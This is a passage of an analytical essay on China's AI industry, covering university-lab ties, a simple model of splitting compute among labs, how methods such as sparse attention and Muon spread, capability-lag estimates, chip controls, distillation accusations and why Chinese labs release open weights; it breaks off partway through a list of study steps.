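Company papers often have university co-authors. Moonshot and Tsinghua jointly wrote a paper on how to run "prefill" as a separate service. Prefill is the stage in which a model processes a user's request before it starts to answer. The online retailer JD.com had even more academic help with its software for running language models. *xLLM Technical Report* (Liu, Peng and colleagues, 2025) lists 53 authors, 29 of them from five universities. Some researchers also work for several organisations at once. Zhou Bowen, for example, directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, holds a chair at Tsinghua and founded the start-up Frontis.ai.

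Such examples show that close cooperation happens in China, but not that it is more common there than in the United States. Stanford HAI's 2025 counts of notable models allow a rough comparison. Universities and their institutes received 5 of the 33 Chinese credits (15%) and 3 of the 52 American ones (6%). This fits the idea that Chinese universities are closer to model development, but two fewer credits for Chinese universities would have removed most of the difference.

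Nearly all of these models were joint efforts. Academia alone produced only one notable model worldwide in 2025, so at least three of Tsinghua's four must have had a partner outside academia. A university that wants to help build a leading model now has to work with someone who can pay for the training. Universities didn't need such partners when models were cheaper. From 2014 to 2025, Stanford and Tsinghua each produced 26 notable models, and Carnegie Mellon produced 25.

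Universities produced similar shares of the two countries' AI papers in 2024, 51% of American papers and 55% of Chinese ones, excluding papers with no known affiliation. Companies wrote about a quarter of the American papers and 18% of the Chinese ones. However, these figures cover every branch of AI and are a poor guide to work on frontier models, which the leading American companies increasingly leave unpublished.

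### What difference the ties could make

University ties might make Chinese labs more likely to publish. Doctoral students need papers for their careers, and according to Xu, advisers let their students work at the labs knowing that the labs will let them publish. A lab that banned publication could lose its interns. American labs that rely on permanent employees face less of this pressure.

AI companies have become less open. Stanford HAI reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and Google no longer disclose the parameter count, training data size or training time of several of their largest models. Companies worldwide wrote 19 of the 100 most-cited AI papers published in 2022 but only 6 of those published in 2024. But nobody on the tour measured whether students cause Chinese labs to publish more, and the labs have other reasons to publish, such as attracting recruits and users. ByteDance's models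 are closed, so if it relies on students as heavily as its competitors do, having students on the team is not enough to make a company open.

Methods might also spread faster. A student who returns to campus after a year at Moonshot knows things that never appear in papers, such as which experiments failed, and may share an adviser with someone at Z.ai. Other labs could then avoid repeating those failed experiments, unless confidentiality rules prevent the students from talking.

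GRPO, a reinforcement-learning technique from DeepSeek, is the best example of a method spreading between Chinese labs, and it could spread without this kind of contact because DeepSeek had published it. Many of the labs White visited had adopted it. GRPO has a model answer the same question several times and reinforces the answers that score above the group's average, which removes the need for a second model to judge how well the first is doing. Researchers told White that they followed American work through the social network X and Hugging Face, and people at more than one lab told Xu that going to academic conferences for ideas had become a waste of time.

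Stanford HAI has measured how quickly knowledge spreads through patents, and it appears to spread more slowly in China than in the US. Ten years after publication, 44% of Chinese AI patents had never been cited by a later patent, compared with 19% of American ones. Citation habits differ between countries, and patents cover inventions of every kind, so this is weak evidence about language models. Still, it doesn't support the idea that Chinese methods generally spread faster.

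Students could also save labs money. White says that ordinary researchers in China earn much less than their American counterparts, but he gives no figures. Doubling staff pay within the same budget would have left MiniMax with a third less to spend on research and development compute in 2025, and Z.ai with 39% less, based on Epoch AI's spending figures. Low pay is therefore a real advantage for companies of this size, though it is unclear how much of the saving comes from students and how much from lower Chinese salaries in general.

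Able students who cost little to hire may also make it easier for new labs to enter. A newcomer may not have to pay them the premium that Korinek and Vipra expected, because their universities have hardly any chips and even a small lab can offer a doctoral student far more computing power. The lab also does not need to outbid OpenAI or Alibaba for someone famous. This might be one reason Xiaomi and Meituan could build competitive teams so quickly. But Alibaba and ByteDance can hire the same students and offer them more chips, and without data on where the students go, it is impossible to tell whether small or large labs benefit more.

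## Whether many developers experiment faster than a few

Having many labs speeds up research only if luck matters a lot compared with computing power, because each extra lab leaves less computing power for the others. Chinese labs borrow and improve each other's methods, sometimes within months. But from late 2025 to spring 2026, their best models improved no faster than the best American ones. Most estimates put them four to eight months behind. Chip shortages and distillation make it hard to tell how much the number of labs affects progress.

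### The case for parallel research

Economists studied this problem long before modern AI. Nelson (1959), in *The Economics of Parallel R and D Efforts*, asked whether the US Air Force, when it didn't know which design for new equipment would work best, should pick one or pay for several and choose between them as results came in. Nelson thought parallel projects made most sense when the air force wanted a large technical advance, engineers were very unsure which approach was best, and prototypes cost little compared with the whole system. He added that it could even be worth developing several systems completely, testing them all and buying only the best. Scherer (2011), in *Parallel R&D Paths Revisited*, found that more approaches are worth backing when success is more valuable and when any single approach is less likely to succeed.

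Language models meet some of these conditions. Researchers cannot reliably predict which changes to a model will help, and a success can be worth billions of dollars. But while a small model can serve as a cheap prototype, a competitive full-size model is expensive. The air force could also cancel a project once another design looked better. Nobody has that power over China's private labs, so ten companies may each finish an expensive model after one of them has found a better approach.

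### Splitting a fixed amount of compute

A made-up example shows what the answer depends on. Suppose the quality of a lab's model is

quality = a × ln(compute) + luck

The logarithm means that every doubling of compute adds the same amount of quality, and the constant *a* sets how large that amount is. Luck covers everything a lab cannot plan, such as whether its favourite idea works. It follows a normal distribution with mean zero and standard deviation σ. A country divides a fixed total of compute equally among its labs, and only its best model counts.

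On average, the luckiest of three labs is 0.85σ above the mean and the luckiest of ten is 1.54σ above it, so going from three labs to ten gains 0.69σ. But each lab's share of the compute falls from a third to a tenth, which lowers each model's quality by a × ln(10/3), or 1.20a. Ten labs therefore produce a better top model than three only if a is below about 0.58σ, which means that ten times as much compute improves a model by less than about 1.3σ.

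The last two columns of the table compare the best model with what a single lab would produce using all the compute.

| Labs | Gain from luck | Cost of splitting compute | Net result if a = 0.4σ | Net result if a = 0.8σ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.85σ | 1.10a | +0.41σ | −0.03σ |
| 10 | 1.54σ | 2.30a | +0.62σ | −0.30σ |
| 30 | 2.04σ | 3.40a | +0.68σ | −0.68σ |

Even when compute matters little, most of the benefit comes from the first few labs. Going from 10 to 30 adds only 0.06σ.

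China also has less compute to divide. *Chinese AI labs are tightening the gap with the US* (Osmonbekov, 2026) cites a White House report that the United States has 74% of the world's compute, so China has at most 26%. If ten Chinese labs split that 26% equally and three American labs split the 74% equally, each American lab would have more than nine times as much compute as each Chinese lab. The ten Chinese labs would then win only if a were below about 0.31σ.

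Public data are too rough to show which case is closer to reality. Epoch AI combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and estimates how much compute went into training some of the models. In July 2025 xAI released Grok 4 and Alibaba released a reasoning version of Qwen3. Grok 4 took about 100 times as much training compute but scored only 2 points higher. OpenAI's GPT-5, released in August, took about 14 times as much compute as Qwen3 and scored almost 5 points higher. Ten times as much compute therefore added about 1 point in the first comparison and 4 in the second. Ten labs would beat three only if luck had a standard deviation of at least 0.8 points based on the first comparison, or 3.1 based on the second. The scores have margins of error of about 3 points either way, and Epoch AI calls its compute estimates for Grok 4 and GPT-5 speculative.

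### Copying before and after the results

The example assumes that each lab's luck is independent. If labs copy each other's plans before anyone knows what works, they all succeed or fail together. If half of the variation in luck is common to every lab, the gain from having ten labs instead of three falls from 0.69σ to 0.49σ, and ten labs win only if a is below about 0.41σ. If all the variation were common, ten labs would be no luckier than one.

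Copying after the results are in has the opposite effect. Suppose each lab's luck is drawn anew every year, and good luck means finding an idea that others can use. If the luckiest lab publishes its idea and everyone adopts it, all the labs start the next year from that lab's level. Ten labs then gain 1.54σ a year, or about 6.2σ in four years. If they keep their ideas secret, each lab's good and bad years partly cancel out, and the best of the ten is only about 3.1σ ahead after four years. Three labs that share everything would be 3.4σ ahead, slightly better than the best of ten that share nothing. Ignoring what is lost by splitting compute among more labs, openness can matter more than the number of labs.

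Real labs cannot adopt every idea fully and at no cost, so these numbers exaggerate the benefit. Publication also helps foreign competitors. An American lab can read a Chinese lab's technical report as soon as other Chinese labs can, and it has more chips for testing the ideas in it.

### Methods that passed between labs

DeepSeek Sparse Attention is the clearest example of a method spreading. Attention is the part of a language model that relates each token to the ones before it, and doubling the length of a text quadruples the number of comparisons. DeepSeek's method adds a small indexer, which uses little compute to score the earlier tokens and pick out those that matter. The model then does the full calculation only for the selected tokens.

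DeepSeek released the first model with this method, V3.2-Exp, on 29 September 2025. Z.ai used it in GLM-5 less than five months later. According to *GLM-5*, the method cut the attention computation for long texts by a factor of 1.5 to 2. DeepSeek had adapted its own model with 943.7 billion tokens of training, but Z.ai found that 20 billion, about 2% as many, were enough for GLM-5. The models differ, so the comparison is not clean, but it suggests that adopting another developer's method can take much less training than introducing it. *SparDA* (2026), a separate paper on faster attention, describes the next version, GLM-5.1, as having DeepSeek's method built in.

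Meituan changed the method for LongCat-2.0 in June 2026. Meituan's *LongCat-2.0*, the description published with the model, identifies two problems in DeepSeek's indexer. It picks tokens scattered across memory, which are slow to fetch, and it still has to score every earlier token. Meituan made three changes:

- The indexer picks more tokens that sit next to each other in memory, so the chips can read them in one go.
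- One round of scoring serves several layers of the network, because neighbouring layers tend to need the same tokens.
- A rough search first narrows the text down to promising blocks, and the indexer scores individual tokens only within those.

DeepSeek meanwhile built on its own work in V4, which it previewed in April. Some of V4's layers compress the stored text before the sparse selection, and others compress it more heavily and skip the selection. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) reports that with a million tokens of text, V4-Pro needs 27% of V3.2's computation per token and 10% of its memory for stored text.

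Muon, a second method, began outside the big labs. It is an optimiser, the procedure that decides how to change a model's weights after each batch of training data. Most optimisers adjust each weight separately, but Muon adjusts a whole table of weights together and evens out the change so that a few strong patterns do not dominate. *EnergyCal* (2026), a paper on optimisers of this type, credits Muon to a web post by Keller Jordan and colleagues from December 2024. Jingyuan Liu and colleagues at Moonshot reported early in 2025 that it worked for large language models, and Z.ai used it in GLM-4.5 that summer. DeepSeek, citing both Jordan and Liu, adopted it for V4 in 2026, more than a year after the method became public.

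Borrowed methods do not always work well together. Z.ai found that Muon performed poorly with another DeepSeek technique, which compresses the data that attention layers store. An attention layer has many heads, which compare tokens in parallel. When Z.ai applied Muon to each head's weights separately, performance recovered on most tests. On a coding test, the score rose from 33.5 to 36.7, compared with 38.5 for a model without the compression.

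DeepSeek made much the same change seven months later. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that applying Muon head by head beat the ordinary version, but cites other researchers when describing the idea. DeepSeek may have learned of it from Z.ai or discovered it independently. If the discovery was independent, two labs did the same work, which is one drawback of having many labs.

A third method, hyper-connections, came from ByteDance. In an ordinary network, a connection carries each layer's input around the layer and adds it to the output. Hyper-connections widen this into several parallel streams, and the network learns how to mix them. DeepSeek found that training often became unstable when it stacked many such layers, because repeated mixing can amplify a signal. For V4, it required the mixing weights to form a matrix with no negative entries, in which every row and column adds up to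 one, so each mix is a kind of average and cannot make the signal grow.

In all three cases one lab improved on another's work, which is consistent with the argument for breadth. But outsiders can trace only the methods that labs disclose, so OpenAI, Anthropic and Google could also be using sparse attention or Muon. Labs also seldom publish their failures, so these examples cannot show how often several Chinese labs wasted compute on the same bad idea.

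### Experiments inside one lab

A company can run parallel research on its own. Before choosing an attention method for GLM-5, which has 744 billion parameters, Z.ai tested four less compute-intensive alternatives on a model with 9 billion. It trained each one on 190 billion tokens and then tested it on searching long documents. With texts of 128,000 tokens, the original model scored 75.3 on one test and the alternatives scored between 44.9 and 69.6. Z.ai then tried DeepSeek's method on a different small model and lost only 0.35 points. It had compared five approaches at small scale and used only the best one in its main model, much as Nelson recommended.

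Outsiders know about these tests only because Z.ai published them. American frontier labs rarely publish such details, but they have far more money for experiments. Denain and Wu's estimates imply that OpenAI spent about $4.5 billion in 2024 on research compute other than the final runs of released models, about 20 times Z.ai's entire annual research compute budget. Not all of that money went to experiments, but even half would be as much as ten times Z.ai's budget.

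A large lab can also stop a failing project early and move the chips to another, and its teams can tell each other what did not work. But those teams answer to the same managers and usually build on the same code, so their projects are less independent than those of separate companies. Managers can also end work on a good idea across the whole lab, while a founder with a separate company can keep pursuing it. Three large labs may therefore run more experiments than ten small ones but explore a narrower range of ideas, though nobody outside the labs has the records needed to check this.

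### How far behind the Chinese models are

Release counts are weak evidence of speed. China released more large-scale models than the United States in 2025 but fewer notable ones, and individual Chinese labs do not seem to release more often than American ones. Between 11 December 2025 and 23 April 2026, OpenAI released GPT-5.2, GPT-5.3 Codex, GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5, while Z.ai released GLM-4.7, GLM-5 and GLM-5.1, and Moonshot released Kimi K2.5 and K2.6.

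Scores are a better guide. In Epoch AI's data, the best Chinese score rose 5.1 points, from 146.5 with DeepSeek-V3.2 in early December to 151.6 with Kimi K2.6 on 20 April. The best American score rose 5.2 points in about the same time, from 154.2 with GPT-5.2 Pro to 159.4 with GPT-5.5 Pro. The Chinese lead passed from DeepSeek to Moonshot, Alibaba and Z.ai, then back to Moonshot, although many of the differences were within the margin of error. Matching the American pace with much less compute is an achievement, but the Chinese labs had an advantage the American leaders lacked, because they could learn from models that were already ahead of them.

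The capability lag, the time one group takes to reach a level that another has already reached, depends on the method:

| Source | What it compares | Period | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI | Best Chinese and best American models | 2023 to 2025 | 7 months on average, between 4 and 14 |
| Epoch AI | Best open-weight and best closed models | January to May 2026 | 4 months, or 6 on a stricter test |
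| DeepSeek | DeepSeek V4 and the frontier | April 2026 | 3 to 6 months |
| CAISI | DeepSeek V4 and the American frontier | April 2026 | 8 months |

Epoch AI calculated the seven-month average by taking the best Chinese model on each day and finding the last date when the leading American model scored no higher, treating scores within one point as equal. The lag was longest in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, 14 months after GPT-4's release. At the end of 2025 the lag was about eight months, because no Chinese model had passed OpenAI's o3, released that April.

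The four-month figure compares open-weight models with closed ones, not Chinese models with American ones, but it is still relevant because the strongest Chinese models in the data, such as Kimi K2.6, had open weights. The test was generous to open models. Epoch AI recalculated the scores many times with random samples of the benchmark results, and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead at least 5% of the time. When Epoch AI required a higher score outright, the lag grew to six months. The average gap was 8 points, and Epoch AI found that the frontier had been rising by 14 points a year, so 8 points is almost seven months of progress. Six or seven months is therefore a better estimate than four of China's lag behind the United States in early 2026.

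Epoch AI warns that even this figure may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private tests, perhaps because their developers tune them more heavily for public ones. American labs also sometimes hold back their best models.

A government evaluation found a similar pattern. CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, tested DeepSeek V4 Pro in April 2026 on nine benchmarks. It treated models like students taking an exam. Each model i has an ability θᵢ and each question j a difficulty δⱼ, and the chance of a right answer is

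p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θᵢ − δⱼ))

Fitting this formula to all the answers gives each model one overall score. V4 scored about the same as GPT-5, which was then eight months old.

DeepSeek's results had put V4 close to Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were only about two months old. The choice of tests explains much of the difference between DeepSeek's results and CAISI's. V4 scored 97% on a public mathematics test, against 100% for GPT-5.5. On a private programming test that CAISI wrote itself, V4 scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. CAISI belongs to a government with a stake in the result, but it had fixed its list of tests in advance, and it reproduced DeepSeek's score on one of them.

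Percentages, such as the AI Index's 2.7% for March 2026, can make the same gap look much smaller. On Epoch AI's scale, an 8-point gap is about 5% of the leader's score, but the frontier took almost seven months to advance that far. A percentage depends on where the scale starts and how closely the scores are bunched, so it is a poor measure of time.

Later results are mixed. *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (scaling01, 2026) reports that Moonshot's Kimi K3 beat Claude Opus 4.8 on 30 of the 35 benchmarks that Moonshot published in July, GPT-5.6 Sol on 19, and Claude Fable 5 on only 12. K3 was much weaker at hacking. A joint British and American evaluation, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (UK AISI and CAISI, 2026), tested models on a 32-step attack against a simulated company network. K3 reached step 17 on average and Z.ai's GLM-5.2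 reached step 11, while the best American models averaged 28.5.

In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) put the overall gap at about 3%, the lowest on record, and said that more developers were now matching DeepSeek. But on Artificial Analysis's revised index, Kimi K3.1 Pro was 12 points behind the leader that month and 19 behind in November.

When Moonshot released Kimi K2 Thinking in November 2025, the American evaluators at CAISI noted that more Chinese companies were building models at China's frontier. But they found K2 Thinking only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1, so the frontier had not moved far.

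### Chip controls and efficiency

A shortage of compute could explain both why Chinese labs lag and why they are good at saving compute. The leading Chinese models of late 2025 took about 4 × 10²⁴ to 5 × 10²⁴ calculations to train, according to Epoch AI, which estimates 6.6 × 10²⁵ for GPT-5. American technology companies are also building faster. Brookings reported that Alphabet, Amazon, Meta and Microsoft announced a combined $650 billion of AI spending for 2026.

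American export controls mainly limit how capable a chip sold to China may be. After the first rules in October 2022, Nvidia made the H800, a version of its best chip with slower links to other chips, and Washington banned its sale to China a year later. DeepSeek designed V3 around the H800. *GLM-5* notes that DeepSeek chose the number of attention heads to suit that chip. Z.ai wanted its model to run well on other hardware, so it used a third fewer heads and made each one larger. It also adapted GLM-5 to seven families of Chinese chips. The controls therefore affected what the labs worked on as well as how much they could do.

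Brendan Burke, an analyst at the research firm Futurum Group, told Osmonbekov that a lack of compute had led Chinese labs to find ways to make attention about ten times simpler, while American labs had at first just used more compute. Z.ai's figure for sparse attention is much lower, a factor of 1.5 to 2. Burke may have had other methods or longer texts in mind.

How much customers save with Chinese models also depends on which American models they are compared with. Ameya Kanitkar, co-founder of the measurement company Larridin, said that Chinese models did reasonably well on about 75% of the engineering tasks the company tracks, at a fifth of the cost of American ones. CAISI found a smaller difference when it compared V4 with GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability. V4 was cheaper on five of seven benchmarks, and its costs ranged from 53% lower to 41% higher. Much of the saving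 Kanitkar described may therefore come from using a less capable model.

If chip scarcity is the main cause of this efficiency, the number of labs matters less. One Chinese lab with few chips would have had the same reason as ten to develop attention methods that need less compute. Scarcity may even make ten labs less useful, because they all concentrate on the same problem. Scarcity alone less easily explains how Meituan fixed weaknesses in DeepSeek's indexer and Z.ai resolved a conflict between two borrowed methods. Those gains needed several teams looking at the same work, though in principle the teams could have belonged to one company.

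### LongCat-2.0 and Chinese chips

LongCat-2.0 could loosen the limit on compute. Meituan described it as the first model with more than a trillion parameters to be both trained and run for users on a cluster of 50,000 Chinese chips, according to The Next Web's *China's Meituan says its new AI model was trained on domestic chips*. Many Chinese models already ran on domestic hardware, but pre-training is much harder because thousands of chips have to work together for weeks, and an unstable run can force a lab to go back to an earlier saved version. Meituan says it never had to do this during its run, which used millions of chip-days and more than 35 trillion tokens.

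LongCat-2.0 uses about 48 billion of its 1.6 trillion parameters for each token. At six calculations per active parameter for each training token, its training took about 10²⁵ calculations. That is roughly twice as many as the leading Chinese models of 2025 used, and almost the same as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But it is less than a sixth of the estimate for GPT-5, which was then almost a year old.

By Meituan's figures, the model was competitive but did not lead. It scored 59.5 on SWE-bench Pro, a test of repairing real software, just above GPT-5.5's 58.6 but well below Claude Opus 4.8's 69.2. On a test of command-line work, it scored 70.8, compared with 73.8 for GPT-5.5 and 78.9 for Opus 4.8. Meituan tested its own model and took most of the American models' coding scores from their developers' reports, so the test conditions may have differed.

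Anyone can download the weights and repeat the tests, but outsiders cannot inspect the training cluster. Meituan has not named the chip it used. According to xyzlabs in *Meituan Trained a 1.6T-Parameter AI Model Without Nvidia GPUs*, Chinese media and online commentators think it was Huawei's Ascend 910C, based on technical clues such as memory size.

Meituan's team had existed since 2023 and launched its first model in late 2025, according to The Standard's *China's Meituan says new AI model trained on domestic chips*, although Gul dates the company's entry into the model race to June 2026. The food-delivery company therefore needed about three years to reach this level, which is fast enough to support the view that newcomers can still join. However, competitors had at least half a year's notice.

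One successful run does not show that China can make enough chips for all its labs. If domestic chips remain scarce, each cluster of 50,000 that one company uses leaves fewer for the others, and the trade-off between many small labs and a few large ones becomes harder.

### Distillation

American officials say instead that so many Chinese labs stay close to the frontier because they learn from the same American models. In February 2026 OpenAI told a congressional committee that DeepSeek staff had found ways around its access restrictions to collect its models' outputs. The same month, Anthropic accused MiniMax, DeepSeek and Moonshot of conducting over 16 million exchanges with its models through more than 24,000 fraudulent accounts, according to Just Security. In April the White House accused entities based mainly in China of "industrial-scale" campaigns, according to Axios' *U.S. accuses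 China of "industrial-scale" campaigns to steal AI secrets* (2026). The Chinese embassy called this "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The most detailed accusation came on 8 September, in a joint advisory from the NSA, the FBI and the cybersecurity agency CISA. It named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai, and listed which American models each had targeted and how they had disguised their requests, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. The agencies called distillation "the core" of the companies' development strategy and "not merely a supplement", CyberScoop reported. They also said that the Chinese government was probably aware of the distillation, according to Defense One's *China is trying to steal US AI models' secrets, intel agencies warn* (2026), and that distillation had let DeepSeek understate its training costs.

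China's foreign ministry called the accusations groundless and credited the country's progress to scientific and technological self-reliance. It did not address the details about accounts and models. The agencies and the American labs have reasons to stress distillation, since it strengthens the case for tighter restrictions on competitors. Outsiders cannot check most of the evidence.

Even if the accusations are accurate, it is unclear how much distillation contributed. The advisory refers to billions of tokens. Ten billion would be only 0.03% of the 33 trillion DeepSeek used to train V4-Pro, so American outputs cannot have replaced ordinary pre-training. But a thousand good examples can sometimes be enough in post-training, so distillation could have helped a lot at that stage.

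Distilling other companies' models cannot explain everything the Chinese labs did. Developers cannot learn from a model's answers how its attention layers work or how to keep 50,000 chips running together. The advisory also did not name Meituan, ByteDance or Xiaomi. Companies routinely distill their own models too. For V4, DeepSeek trained separate models for mathematics, coding and other fields, then used them as teachers for the final model.

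The gap between public and private test results fits the accusation, because a student model may copy its teacher's answers to familiar kinds of problems without gaining the same general ability. But tuning a model for public benchmarks would produce the same gap without distillation.

Distillation's most important effect on the argument about breadth may be that it makes labs more alike. Six companies that distill from Claude or GPT are likely to share the same strengths and blind spots, so they count as fewer than six independent attempts. All six would also suffer at once if American labs managed to block access.

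A crackdown on distillation would partly test whether it was the core of these companies' strategy. If it was, their lag should grow once distillation becomes difficult, and companies outside the six should lose less ground. Ahmed's warning of a nine-month lag fits that prediction, but concurrent export controls could also cause such a lag.

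## Why Chinese labs release weights and most American labs do not

The best explanation is commercial. OpenAI and Anthropic earn tens of billions of dollars a year by selling access to their models, and publishing the weights would put that income at risk. Most Chinese labs have much less income to lose and more to gain from attention. Chip shortages, money from other businesses and official encouragement also push some of them toward releasing weights, but ByteDance has all three and still keeps its best models closed. The pattern may also depend on Beijing's permission. In October 2026, Beijing proposed export controls on the largest models.

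### Degrees of openness

A developer can publish several things besides the weights, and each of them is useful to outsiders in a different way.

| What the developer provides | What outsiders can do | Examples |
|---|---|---|
| Access only | Send requests and study the answers | Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra, Doubao |
| Weights | Run and change the model on their own machines | Kimi K3.1 Pro, LongCat-2.0 |
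| Detailed technical report | Learn the design and copy the methods | DeepSeek V4, GLM-5 |
| Training data | Check what the model learned from, including any test questions | Most of the data for Nvidia's Nemotron |
| Training code | Repeat or adapt the training | Often private, even for open-weight models |
| Permissive licence | Build and sell products with few conditions | Reflection's Beam 1.0 |

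Open weights reveal a model's size, because anyone can count the parameters in the file. Closed developers can keep the size secret, as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google now do for several of their largest models.

But a model's weights reveal little about how the developer made it. The file does not list the training data, the cost or the chips, so outsiders cannot use it to check Meituan's claim about Chinese processors or the American agencies' claim that DeepSeek understated its training costs. A closed developer can disclose more on some subjects than an open one. OpenAI's system cards, for instance, describe how the company tested models whose weights it has not released.

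### What a lab gives up by publishing

A lab that releases a model's weights can lose traffic to other companies, as Z.ai did with GLM-5.3 Flash. After the release, Z.ai's own traffic for the model on OpenRouter fell by 70% because other companies took over most of the use. Its share fell to a quarter of what it had been, so total use would have had to quadruple for Z.ai to keep its original traffic.

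A little-known lab can hope for growth on that scale, because few customers would have tried its model otherwise. Anthropic would find such growth much harder. If it published its weights and its annualised revenue of about $65 billion also fell by 70%, it would have less than $20 billion a year left, while its computing and related infrastructure cost almost $10 billion in a single quarter of 2026. The loss would probably be smaller, since OpenRouter's customers switch more easily than most and many large companies would pay the developer for reliability and support, but it could still be far more than Anthropic could afford.

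Labs also release weights for reasons other than traffic. Webster (2026) argues in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* that Chinese start-ups learned from the attention DeepSeek received how much an open release can help them find investors and staff. Open weights may also reassure foreign customers who do not want to send their data to a Chinese company.

If this explanation is right, labs with large sales should keep their weights closed and challengers should release theirs, whatever their country. That is mostly what happens. Reflection, an American newcomer, released the weights of Beam 1.0. ByteDance sells access to its best models, and it has China's most popular chatbot and the highest AI revenue of the six Chinese companies Epoch AI compared.

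Alibaba fits this pattern less well. When it released Qwen3.8-Max in August 2026, its models trailed only Anthropic's on the Arena leaderboard (Zhang, 2026, *Alibaba, MiniMax to open-source new AI models*), yet it promised to publish the weights. But Alibaba's annualised AI revenue was less than 4% of Anthropic's, so revenue is a better predictor than test results of whether a lab will release its weights.

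Investors' expectations are a weaker explanation. OpenAI's latest valuation is about 31 times its annualised revenue. That makes sense only if sales keep growing fast, which would be difficult if competitors sold the same model. But DeepSeek is valued at about 92 times its revenue and still releases its weights. Its industrial investors may care more about using good models than about DeepSeek's sales, and those who bought shares in June agreed to wait a long time before selling.

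### Income from other businesses

Meituan makes money from food delivery and Xiaomi from phones, so both can afford to give models away. They may also gain from having outsiders test and improve what they publish. Ma Jihua, a telecoms analyst, told Zhang that closed models are products, while open ones create ecosystems. Developers who build their software around a model have a reason to keep using the tools and services that go with it. Alibaba can benefit directly, since some Qwen users will rent computing from its cloud business.

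Nvidia is in a similar position in the United States. Anyone who runs an open model needs chips, so Nvidia can profit from a model without selling access to it. In 2026 Nvidia and other technology companies published a statement, "Open Weights and American AI Leadership", arguing that the United States needed widely used open models as well as the best hardware. The Department of Energy also began the Genesis Open Models Initiative to support open-weight models for science.

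Developers that release weights do get free work from outsiders, but the amount is unpredictable and can differ greatly between two models from the same developer. Jin and colleagues examined 1,981 American and Chinese open-weight models on a public leaderboard. Of these, 189 were developers' official releases, and the other 1,792 were versions that other people had made from them. In one comparison of small models, people had made 207 versions of one of Alibaba's Qwen models and 55 of one of Meta's Llama models. In another, with slightly larger models, Llama had 287 and Qwen only 33.

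Companies with other income can afford to publish weights, but many choose not to. Google has its advertising business and keeps Gemini closed, and Tencent and Baidu also keep their flagship models closed. ByteDance may have more to protect than Meituan because its model is the main attraction of its Doubao app, whereas Meituan's customers come for food delivery rather than for its LongCat model.

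### Chips

A company that sells access to a model needs enough chips to answer every customer's requests. Webster points out that Chinese labs have trouble meeting demand while also training their next models. A lab that publishes its weights lets other companies serve customers on their own chips, and losing those customers hurts less if the lab could not have served them all. When Z.ai lost most of its GLM-5.3 Flash traffic on OpenRouter, it freed computing power that it could use for research.

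At least one leading lab depends on chips abroad. Moonshot usually releases a major model every six months. It expects this to take 12 months or more if it loses all access to overseas computing, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026).

A shortage of chips makes it easier for a lab to accept that others will run its models, but it does not force the lab to publish them. ByteDance operates under the same American export controls and serves Doubao's users itself. A shortage can also give a lab a reason to keep its models closed, because each request it processes has to earn more. When Alibaba and Z.ai kept several models closed in spring 2026, while chips were still scarce, ChinaTalk blamed a lack of money.

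### Academic habits and official encouragement

Academic habits are a better explanation for Chinese labs' technical reports than for their open weights. Doctoral students at these labs want to publish papers, but they can do that without releasing a model. ByteDance's researchers described hyper-connections, the method DeepSeek later adapted for V4, while the company kept Doubao closed. American companies used to do much the same. In 2017, Google published the paper that began the language-model era, and it went on to build closed products with the idea.

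The Chinese government has promoted open technology for more than a decade. Jin and colleagues trace the policy from the "Internet Plus" strategy of 2015 through two five-year plans to the "AI Plus" guidelines of 2025, which called for "a thriving open-source ecosystem". In July 2026 an industry ministry official announced that global downloads of Chinese open models had passed 10 billion, according to Global Times' *Global downloads of China's open-source AI models exceed 10 billion* (2026).

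But Jin and colleagues acknowledge that both countries had policies favouring open-source AI before the chip controls tightened, so government encouragement alone cannot explain why the two industries differ. It also has not led ByteDance, Tencent or Baidu to publish their flagship models. The Chinese government's permission may matter more than its encouragement. Webster reasons that Beijing could have stopped any of the big releases, so officials must have judged the risks of DeepSeek V4, GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3 acceptable.

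### Misuse as a reason to stay closed

American labs also cite the danger of misuse. Anthropic limited Mythos to selected partners because of the model's skill at hacking. A company that keeps the weights can also withdraw a model after release, by choice or on a government's orders, which it could not do if people had already downloaded the weights. In June 2026 the American government ordered Anthropic to keep foreign nationals from using Mythos and another advanced model, Fable. Anthropic could not check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone, as The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026) reports.

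Webster notes that American companies keep even their trailing models closed. Fear of misuse is a convincing reason to withhold Mythos, but a much weaker one for old models. Once a free Chinese model can do everything an old American one can, publishing the American one gives attackers little new. The companies may want to keep selling older models at lower prices, or to hide designs they still use in newer ones. OpenAI and Google do publish GPT-OSS and Gemma, but these are small enough that they probably take few sales from the companies' best models.

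### Alibaba's changes of course

Alibaba published more than 100 open-weight models in its Qwen 2.5 family in 2024, but in spring 2026 it offered two new Qwen models only through its cloud service. On 3 August, it began selling access to Qwen3.8-Max, its most powerful model yet, with 2.4 trillion parameters, and said it would release the weights a week later.

Moonshot also sells access to its models before releasing the weights. Kimi K3.1 Pro was on sale in October, and Moonshot released the weights in November. The delay makes the lab the only seller while interest is highest, and outside developers still get the model. Waiting a few weeks does them little harm, but a year's delay would amount to keeping the model closed, because newer models would have overtaken it by then.

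Competition explains two changes of direction within a few months better than anything that stays constant, such as a company's nationality or academic culture. Moonshot had published the weights of Kimi K3 on 27 July, a week before Alibaba's announcement, so a closed Qwen would have had to compete with a free model of similar size. Alibaba may also have been responding to President Xi Jinping, who had called for open-source development on 17 July.

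### Did American restrictions make China more open?

Jin and colleagues made the most detailed attempt to connect Chinese openness with American policy. They studied four events: the CHIPS and Science Act of 9 August 2022, which subsidised American chipmaking, and the export controls of 7 October 2022, 17 October 2023 and 2 December 2024. For each event they took these steps:

1. They counted how often developers forked each project on GitHub in the five weeks before and after the event, and compared every week with the last one before it.
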